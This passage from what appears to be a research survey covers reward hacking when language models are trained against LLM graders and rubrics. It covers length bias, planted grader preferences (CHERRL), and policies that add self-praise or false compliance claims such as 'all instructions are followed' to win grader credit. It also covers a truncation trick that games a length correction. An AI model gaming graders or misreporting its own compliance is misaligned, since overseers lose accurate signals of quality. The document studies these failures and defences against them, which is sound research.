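$$\text{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right]$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the overall gap in strength between the two models. In the length term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, and std is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length counts for less, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the grader's preference in this pairing. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$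 is the difference in how difficulty affects the two models.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as though both answers were equally long, and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. In an invented example, the strength term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0.1, $\phi$ is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the three terms sum to 0.36, which gives the model a 59 per cent chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40 per cent, so the model was favoured only because its answer was longer.

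After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent across the concise and detailed prompts. Some models changed places. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent, while a fine-tuned Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters fell from 34.9 to 30.0. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in common the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Lambert points out that Arena voters also like longer answers. If removing the effect of length still brought the grader closer to them, the grader had probably been giving length more weight than people do.

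A developer can exploit the correction by cutting answers down to a few characters wherever the model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to shortness and discounts them. When GPT-4's answers were cut in this way, the correction raised their win rate from 3.7 per cent to 25.9 per cent. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of $\phi$, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

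Style control extends the same idea to layout. The operators of Chatbot Arena introduced it in 2024 for rankings based on human votes, and evaluations with LLM graders can use it in the same way. Besides length, it counts the markdown headings, list items and bold passages in each answer:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big[\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big]$$

Here $d_k$ is the normalised difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's influence on the votes. The ranking uses only the strengths $\theta$, which amounts to setting every style difference to zero. Dubois and colleagues had pointed out that their regression could include further features in this way. Someone has to think of each feature and find a way to count it, which is easy for headings and much harder for a confident tone.

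At least one current rubric benchmark adjusts for length with a simpler rule. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinical conversations, deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, gives GPT-5.6 Terra a raw score of 62.4 and an average response of 3,618 characters. The excess of 1,618 characters costs about 4.8 points, leaving 57.6. (If the deduction applies to each response separately, the true figure is a little lower, because responses under 2,000 characters earn nothing back.)

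The rule subtracts points for length, but a longer answer can still score higher. Suppose the positive criteria for a question add up to 30 points. An extra 500 characters that meet one more 5-point criterion add 16.7 points to the score, while the length penalty subtracts 1.47. Padding that meets no criterion only lowers the score. That seems roughly right for a benchmark whose criteria capture what matters, but the rule offers little protection if a model can meet criteria by mentioning things without improving the answer.

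### Penalties and bounds during training

Correcting an evaluation for length does not change the policy. To stop answers from growing longer, developers have to change the reward or the training data, and most methods have drawbacks.

The obvious way to correct for length is to subtract something from the reward for every extra token. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not rise at all on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but simulated annotators preferred them to the normally trained policy's answers only 44 per cent of the time. Those annotators may be biased towards longer answers, so the true loss in quality could be smaller.

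Length-regularised preference optimisation builds the penalty into DPO. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, p + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the winning and losing answers in tokens, and $p$ is how far training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. At the start of a round $p$ is zero, and without the length term every pair would pull on the policy with a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.12, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.88. The policy therefore learns mostly from answers that won despite being short.

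Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using a reward model built on GPT-4's rankings. Without a length penalty, its AlpacaEval answers reached about 5,600 characters, with a raw win rate of 57.6 per cent and a length-controlled win rate of 45.5 per cent. With the penalty, answers averaged 2,045 characters and both win rates were close to 50 per cent. However, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 72.0 to 65.8 per cent, with most of the drop in the second round, when the penalty was introduced. They give no mathematics score for training without the penalty, so the repeated rounds of preference training may have caused the drop instead.

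Other methods try to remove the effect of length from the reward model itself. ODIN (2024) trains a reward model to predict length and quality separately, so that the language model can be trained on the quality score alone. This requires access to the reward model's weights, so, as Dubois and colleagues note, it does not carry over directly to a commercial LLM grader that developers can only prompt, whereas a regression on the grader's outputs could.

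Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data instead, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and beat those from standard training 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with people only 52.6 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, so it had learned almost nothing from that dataset once length no longer predicted the preferred answer.

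A hard cap on length can backfire if the grader scores only the text that fits under it. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries and is trained on rewards from a relevance model. The relevance model is not an LLM grader, but it has a comparable weakness for overlapping keywords. The training program cut each rewrite off at the maximum length before scoring it. Text past the cut did not affect the reward, so training did not discourage the model from exceeding the limit. The fix multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks once a rewrite exceeds a target length, and penalised every rewrite that hit the cap.

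A softer limit penalizes responses as they approach the cap. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, uses Qwen3-32B to grade open-ended tasks. Its length penalty starts when a response comes within 2,048 tokens of the maximum and rises linearly to 1. When the grader supplies the whole accuracy score, one extra mark out of ten adds about 0.09 to the reward, so a response can go about 180 tokens into the penalty zone before the penalty cancels that gain. This keeps responses from running into the limit, but it doesn't stop an answer from growing from 300 tokens to 1,500 when the limit is much higher.

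Raj and colleagues tried three designs for the hidden reasoning of their Indic model:

- A bonus for the shortest reasoning in a group drove its average length from 6,020 characters to zero. The grader's scores went up all the same.
- A two-sided target, which penalised reasoning for being either too short or too long, cut reasoning by 60 per cent and cost more than 25 points on AIME, a competition mathematics test.
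- A one-sided bound, which they adopted, charges nothing up to a generous budget and penalises only reasoning that exceeds it.

The two-sided target failed because a policy can change the length of its output far more easily than it can solve a harder problem. It can therefore easily get a reward for approaching a particular length, whether or not the problem needs that length. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reported the same problem when trying to lengthen reasoning by rewarding closeness to a target. Length settled at the target, but accuracy did not improve.

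Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, even a small length bonus can determine the update when the answers otherwise score almost alike. A one-sided bound adds no difference between their scores while every answer stays within the budget. In an earlier branch of the project, Raj and colleagues also kept the divisor from falling below 0.05, so that tiny differences in reward stayed tiny.

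Some methods vary how much length they allow with the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one that estimates difficulty from how many of the policy's attempts are correct, then penalises length more heavily on easy prompts than on hard ones. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* ended up giving its length reward only when the final answer was right. Both methods depend on knowing which answers are correct, and that information is missing for open-ended writing. Using the grader's score instead would make the extra length depend on the grader's preferences.

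### Where length corrections fall short

Even a perfect length correction would not remove a grader's other preferences, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik measured in most graders. Under a length limit, a policy can still use its words for whatever else scores well. The query rewriter in *CoRe*, for example, stayed within its cap but added hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant, and so matched more keywords.

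A length correction can also penalise answers that need to be long. The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval removes the whole effect of length on the verdict, including the part due to the extra information in longer answers. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the method's assumption that one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. HealthBench Professional deducts the same 5.9 points from a 4,000-character answer whether the question was simple or involved six interacting drugs. According to Lambert, Starling Beta gained ten places on Chatbot Arena with longer answers that really did help the people rating them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own penalty, because length is not the same as verbosity, and suggest training a reward model to recognise verbosity directly.

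Most of these corrections would have missed the damage to the Indic model, because an extra 9 to 17 tokens fits inside any sensible length budget. The same policy also often copied out the source text when asked to translate it into English, and the share of its output in English script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent. Raj and colleagues repaired much of this by distillation, training the policy to match the word-by-word probabilities of the model from before it was trained with the grader. That recovered 84 per cent of the loss on extractive questions, though the prompts used for distillation contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The policy kept about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but lost 2.6 points on a test of instruction following, a skill that had not needed repair.

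## How training finds a grader's taste in formatting, tone and self-praise

Researchers can track how much longer answers get during training by counting words. Other preferences are harder to track because nobody has a full list of what a given grader likes or knows the true quality of most answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who split a grader's score into quality, bias and random error, get around this by adding one bias of their own choosing to the grader and recording how the policy responds. Their system is called CHERRL, short for controllable hacking environment for rubric-based reinforcement learning.

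### A grader with a planted preference

Two graders read every answer. One marks it against the task's rubric and gives a clean score, normally between 0 and 1. The other looks only for the planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and $b = 0$ if not. The training score is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 that contains the feature therefore gets 0.9, and beats an answer with a clean score of 0.8 that lacks it.

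The first grader is "clean" only in the sense that nobody has added a bonus, so it still has whatever preferences it came with. As a check, two of the researchers used the same rubrics to mark answers from 24 points in the training runs, and their marks differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. Qwen3.5-27B played both graders. One set of tasks, VerInstruct, tests whether an answer follows detailed instructions, and the other was HealthBench. On each set, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four preferences, one per run:

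- Particular words, such as "empower" and its relatives on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- A layout in three explicit parts.
- A warm tone, with blessings or reassuring phrases at the end.
- Self-praise, such as a postscript declaring that the answer meets every requirement.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The training score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were the warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench, where the two scores stayed close together to the end.

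### Dating the start of the hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues combine two measurements to determine when hacking began. The first is the average gap between the training score and the clean score at each step. The two scores differ only by the bonus, so the gap equals 0.5 times the share of answers that received it. A gap of 0.10 therefore means that one answer in five received the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, which is detected by simple pattern matching rather than by the grader.

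The gap and the share are both smoothed over five steps, and onset is the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent). They took the most common result of the 12 combinations as the onset, and the earliest and latest as the range.

This definition marks when the feature has become common but doesn't measure quality, so the clean score may start to fall earlier or later. The share is also easier to reach than it sounds, because "high-scoring" means a training score of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus can reach that with a clean score of 0.49, while an answer without it has to be almost perfect.

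The onsets differ by a factor of seven. The last column gives the odds ratio between the feature and success on the task.

| Tasks | Planted preference | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
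| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

### Why some preferences are found sooner

The explanation that Wang, Hao and colleagues propose is that a policy finds a preference sooner when the feature already tends to accompany good answers. They count an answer as a success if its clean score is above 0.5, and compare the odds of seeing the feature in successes and in failures:

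$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{success})\,/\,\big(1 - P(\text{feature} \mid \text{success})\big)}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{failure})\,/\,\big(1 - P(\text{feature} \mid \text{failure})\big)}$$

Suppose 40 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures contain the feature. The odds of finding it are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, among successes and 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, among failures, so the odds ratio is about 1.56. If the feature appears in 30 per cent of successes and 45 per cent of failures, the ratio is 0.52, close to the figure for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio of 1 means that the feature and success are unrelated.

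GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a phrase that tends to appear in successful answers becomes more common even without the bonus. If the phrase tends to appear in failed answers instead, GRPO makes it less common, and it can spread only if the bonus outweighs that effect.

Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which with six points just misses the usual standard of significance (p is about 0.06). Wang, Hao and colleagues write that the relationship holds at every bonus size, but their follow-up runs, which repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, show the reverse. With a bonus of 0.3, layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same happened with a bonus of 1.0. Even in the main runs, computing the odds ratio over the first 30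 steps instead of the first 60 reverses the order of these two settings.

A simpler explanation for the late appearance of the layout habit may be that the layout is hard for a 4-billion-parameter model to produce. Self-praise is better evidence for the odds-ratio account. The policy could easily produce self-praise when asked, but this habit appeared last and had by far the lowest odds ratio on both sets of tasks.

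Even there, the odds ratio doesn't account for how common the feature is to begin with. GRPO can only reinforce a feature that appears in some of the sampled answers. If one answer in a thousand contains it, less than 1 per cent of groups of eight will include such an answer, and the bonus has no effect in the rest. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, since medical answers seldom come in three rigid parts and answers to formal instructions seldom end with a blessing. They expect that the model would find these bonuses too with much longer training, but this is a guess.

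### How fast a habit spreads

Once hacking had begun, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs, the exception being layout on VerInstruct.

Wang, Hao and colleagues suspected that the three-part layout was harder for the policy to write than the other features. To test this, they prompted the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It managed the words every time, the warm tone in 98.67 per cent of attempts and self-praise in 95 per cent, but the layout in only 66 per cent. Because the policy learned only one of the four features slowly, this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, but anyone worried about a particular feature could easily repeat the test.

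A larger bonus did not make the layout spread faster. The share of answers with the layout took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Wang, Hao and colleagues take this as further evidence that difficulty sets the pace. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes, since it can cancel out the size of a bonus. Some of the growth may also have had nothing to do with the bonus. A comparison with a run trained on the clean score alone would settle this.

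For words on HealthBench, a larger bonus sped up the feature's early spread. The feature reached 20 per cent of answers at step 139 with the smallest bonus, step 93 with the middle one and step 80 with the largest. It then took only 18 to 29 more steps to reach 60 per cent, so a developer who inspects samples every 50 steps could see an occasional "feel free" at one check and find it in most answers at the next.

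### What the policy loses

Hacking kept the policy from learning much of what it otherwise would have. The table compares each hacked policy with one trained on the same tasks without a bonus. IFBench tests instruction following with constraints that a program can check, so a grader's taste can't affect the scores. In Arena-Hard, an LLM grader compares pairs of answers to difficult general prompts.

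| Policy | IFBench (VerInstruct training) | Arena-Hard (VerInstruct training) | HealthBench (HealthBench training) | Arena-Hard (HealthBench training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | not hacked | not hacked |
| Warm tone | not hacked | not hacked | 43.2 | 10.7 |
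| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The bonus for self-praise did the most damage on both sets of tasks and left the policy worse than before training. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and warm tone cancelled most of the gain from training. A developer who only compared the final policy with the starting model would have seen a small improvement and might well have been satisfied.

The Arena-Hard scores hardly fell, and Wang, Hao and colleagues conjecture that the grader there shares some of the planted preferences. After VerInstruct training, the self-praising policy scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a bonus, which fits the conjecture, although it scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench. But after HealthBench training, the self-praising policy scored 2.1 points lower on Arena-Hard, which the conjecture does not predict. The Arena-Hard scores all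 lie between 7 and 11, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. One could test the conjecture by deleting the self-praise from the answers and having the same grader compare them again.

### How planted preferences differ from natural ones

CHERRL shows that ordinary training can find a preference that nobody told the policy about. It also provides a known answer for testing detection methods, including its creators' own log-reading agent. It is weaker evidence of how fast or how badly a policy would exploit the preferences that graders already have.

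The planted bonus in CHERRL is worth half the range of the clean score, and a terrible answer gets it as easily as a good one. Natural biases often shrink when the difference in quality is obvious. For example, the graders that Yin and colleagues tested almost never chose a neatly laid out wrong solution over a plain correct one. A policy exploiting such a bias would have to keep its answers reasonably good, so the loss in quality might be smaller than CHERRL suggests.

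On the other hand, natural preferences may be easier for a policy to find. Most of the planted features had little to do with success or tended to accompany failure, but headings, thoroughness and a confident tone probably accompany good answers more often than not. If the odds-ratio account is right, a policy would pick up such features early, while its answers really are improving, which would make the features harder to notice. A real grader's preferences also overlap, whereas CHERRL plants one at a time, and all the runs used one small policy. The step numbers therefore should not be applied to other training runs.

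### Self-praise in ordinary training

Self-praise also appears when nobody has deliberately added a bonus for it. In the best-measured case, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026, *OPD Before RL*) trained models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B judging whether the answers met the rubric criteria. At step 600 of one run, a phrase search flagged 75.2 per cent of answers for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length.

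One task asked the policy to derive a formula in statistical physics. The policy wrote that the derivation had been presented, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this answer full marks, while an answer from a different policy that wrote out actual formulas got 0.648.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same grader rescore the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of its original score had come from claims the grader could have checked against the text it was given. Only the flagged answers were rescored, and they lost about 0.57 each on average.

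The habit may have started before reinforcement learning. This policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and had instructions to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that some claims of compliance still got into the larger model's answers, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. If so, the policy would already have been making some of these claims when reinforcement learning began, whereas in CHERRL the feature took more than 450 steps to emerge.

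They compared this with a policy that had instead learned from the larger model by writing its own answers and matching the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7 per cent of its answers were flagged, and regrading barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). The two kinds of preparation differ in several ways, so the comparison does not prove that copied claims were the cause. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise the score from the larger model's prompt, the policy trained on that model's answers learned to write outlines that got credit without the required content. Cleaner examples seem to have changed the form of the hacking without preventing it.

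In creative writing, the same habit appears as a note after the story explaining why it is good. *Writing-Zero* (2025) measured these notes on an internal test set. In a model that had only imitated examples, they averaged 125 units of length, about a tenth of the response. Training that model's counterpart with a reward model that outputs a single number produced notes averaging 417, or 22 per cent of the response. Training with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement, produced notes averaging 58. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different algorithms, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference, but training can clearly either amplify or reduce a model's existing habit of self-justification.

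### Favourite words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in which the words were not planted. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The company traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore roughly 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

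The reward meant to encourage that personality favoured creature words. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward scored those with the words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited. OpenAI does not say whether an LLM grader produced this reward. The preference was probably not arbitrary, since the personality was supposed to be playful and a goblin metaphor is one way to be playful. Creature words accompanied success, and CHERRL's account predicts early discovery under that condition.

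The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. CHERRL did not test for this kind of spread. OpenAI thinks later training contributed to it by using some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate. The company retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to its coding tool's prompt.

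Stories can acquire stock phrases in the same way. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that its policy sometimes fell back on openings such as "Early morning..." because the reward model for writing reliably scored them well. It also reports that this reward model had a mild bias towards sophisticated-sounding terms. Such an opening becomes a fault when every story starts that way, but a grader that reads one story at a time cannot detect the repetition.

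### Rules against praise

Several developers now write rules against flattery and self-praise into the grading. The strictest are in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), in which Huang, Zhuang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 10,000 rubrics for writing, empathy and following instructions. In early runs the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in answers with suspiciously high scores and wrote a filter for two of them. Any answer that opens with praise for the user's question, or includes praise for the answer itself, now scores zero no matter how good the rest is.

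The filter counts "This is a great question" as praise, but not "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because that is about the subject and not the question. Self-evaluation includes notes at the end and bold labels that describe the answer's tone. Huang and colleagues report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and that it let them train for longer, but they describe this improvement only in words. The check for opening praise covers only the first sentence, so a policy under enough pressure might learn to put the compliment in the second.

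*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a policy that inserted claims such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the grader. Fine-tuning the grader helped, and the developers also added two criteria to every rubric, one of which requires the answer to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluation. An answer earns a reward only if it meets every criterion, so an answer that fails this one earns nothing, much as in the filter that Huang and colleagues use. If the reward were a weighted average of the criteria, a policy that failed the one about self-praise might still earn more overall if the praise misled the grader on several others.

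Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, graded its own answers to open-ended tasks during training by comparing them in pairs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes rubrics that ban opening compliments and any sentence explaining why the response is good. A broader criterion is an objective tone without flattery. For tasks with detailed instructions, there was a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. The model could weigh most of the rubrics against its own prior judgement when comparing answers, so the rules were less strict than a filter. They show that the developers considered praise a risk, but not how often it occurred.

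The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* also acknowledges that its grading criteria may reward answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, so the model may at times overstate its certainty. The rules against self-assessment cover disclaimers and hedges, such as "this may not be accurate", and other criteria favour a single clear answer. Praise and admissions of doubt are both comments by the model on its own work, so a rule that bans such comments removes useful warnings along with the boasting.

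## Meeting a rubric's criteria without writing a better answer

Gunjal and colleagues proposed training on rubrics partly to avoid the superficial preferences that reward models learn. A rubric lists what should count toward the score. If a criterion requires the answer to tell the patient to get an X-ray, headings and a confident tone should earn no points.

In symbols, the weighted share of criteria met is

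$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the grader judges that answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. A policy can raise this score only by getting the grader to credit more criteria. Because the same criteria apply at every training step and many are easy to satisfy, the policy may still learn to game the score, though this looks harder than gaming an overall mark.

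### Why a fixed list is a stable target

Yang, Guo and colleagues observe in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that large rubric collections repeat many generic criteria across prompts, such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized". A policy can satisfy "well-organized" wherever it appears by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest contains. Once the policy finds this shortcut, training reinforces it at every later step and on every prompt that shares the criterion.

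Gunjal and colleagues tried using a single list of generic criteria for all prompts. It did worse than criteria written for each prompt, which they attributed to the generic list missing what each question needed.

Criteria written for one prompt can also reward things a good answer doesn't need. Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics, for a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow. Some of its 16 criteria call for the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", two uses each of two synonymous names for the condition, and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two others reward a brief answer that sticks to the age range. A one-sentence reply that the condition mostly affects children aged 1 to 4, with a peak between 2 and 3, would answer the question well but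 meet only about four of the 16 criteria.

### Grader errors

A rubric score can mislead because the grader credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the answer meets the criteria but is still poor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with RubricHub rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training grader. Unlike Wang, Hao and colleagues in CHERRL, they did not plant a bias in the graders.

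Three reference graders from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Because only the grader changes, if the gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's scores grows, that points to errors by the training grader rather than faults in the rubric. On answers from the untrained policy, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

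Mahmoud and colleagues' main measure is the exploitation rate, computed every 25 steps as the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training grader since the last check that all three reference graders rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions, showed the same rise as the smaller policy.

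Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, confirm that the policy got worse. Under GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members scored about 80 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. gpt-oss-120b also scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel's members agree with one another more than 95 per cent of the time, so they may well share some mistakes.

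Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases. Three kinds of error account for them:

- Half-met compound criteria (36.0 per cent). The criterion calls for two or more things and the answer supplies only some of them.
- Implicit content credited as explicit (34.6 per cent). The answer never makes the required point, or makes it without the required reason, and the grader fills in the rest.
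- Loose matches (29.4 per cent). The answer covers the right topic, or a related concept, but not the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, though both training graders come from OpenAI and a single model wrote all the descriptions.

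An experiment in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) provides evidence of the second kind of error. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the graders still gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, so the true error could be smaller, but removing the relevant content clearly reduced credit much less than it should have.

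In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model writes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Their remedy is to have the grader give three marks per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three marks.

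### When the grader is right and the answer is still worse

Better grading does not help if the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b, where grader errors were least common. The three reference graders compared its answers with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without.

With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The rubric-free graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

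| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, which is the quality that a list of things to mention rewards most directly. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that those rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those checking for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. This imbalance is hard to avoid because there are many more ways for an answer to be wrong, bloated or off the point than there are facts it should contain.

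The policy improved most on criteria that were easy to meet. Before training, it met 25.6 per cent of the criteria asking for a safety disclaimer; afterwards it met 60.4 per cent, a gain of 35 points. On criteria asking for specific factual statements, it gained 12.5 points. As answers to a prompt met more of the "contains" criteria, they also made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise, so the additional mistakes apparently came mainly from making more claims.

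The prompt for the rubric-free comparison was not entirely neutral. It told the graders to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five qualities they rated, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding. A grader with those instructions would be fairly likely to prefer the original model. The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5 per cent of the weight goes to errors and unwanted content. The overall rating there fell by only 0.24, although factual correctness still fell by 0.42. The direction of the result seems solid, but the prompt probably accounts for some of the preference for the original model.

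### Whether the weighted sum is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to how the criteria are combined. A policy scored by a weighted sum can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with unrequested advice. When told "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on such a sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

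To test the explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B several times on the same medical criteria, changing only how they converted the criteria into a score. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set that physicians agreed on. That set mostly concerns whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
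|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, all of a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem.

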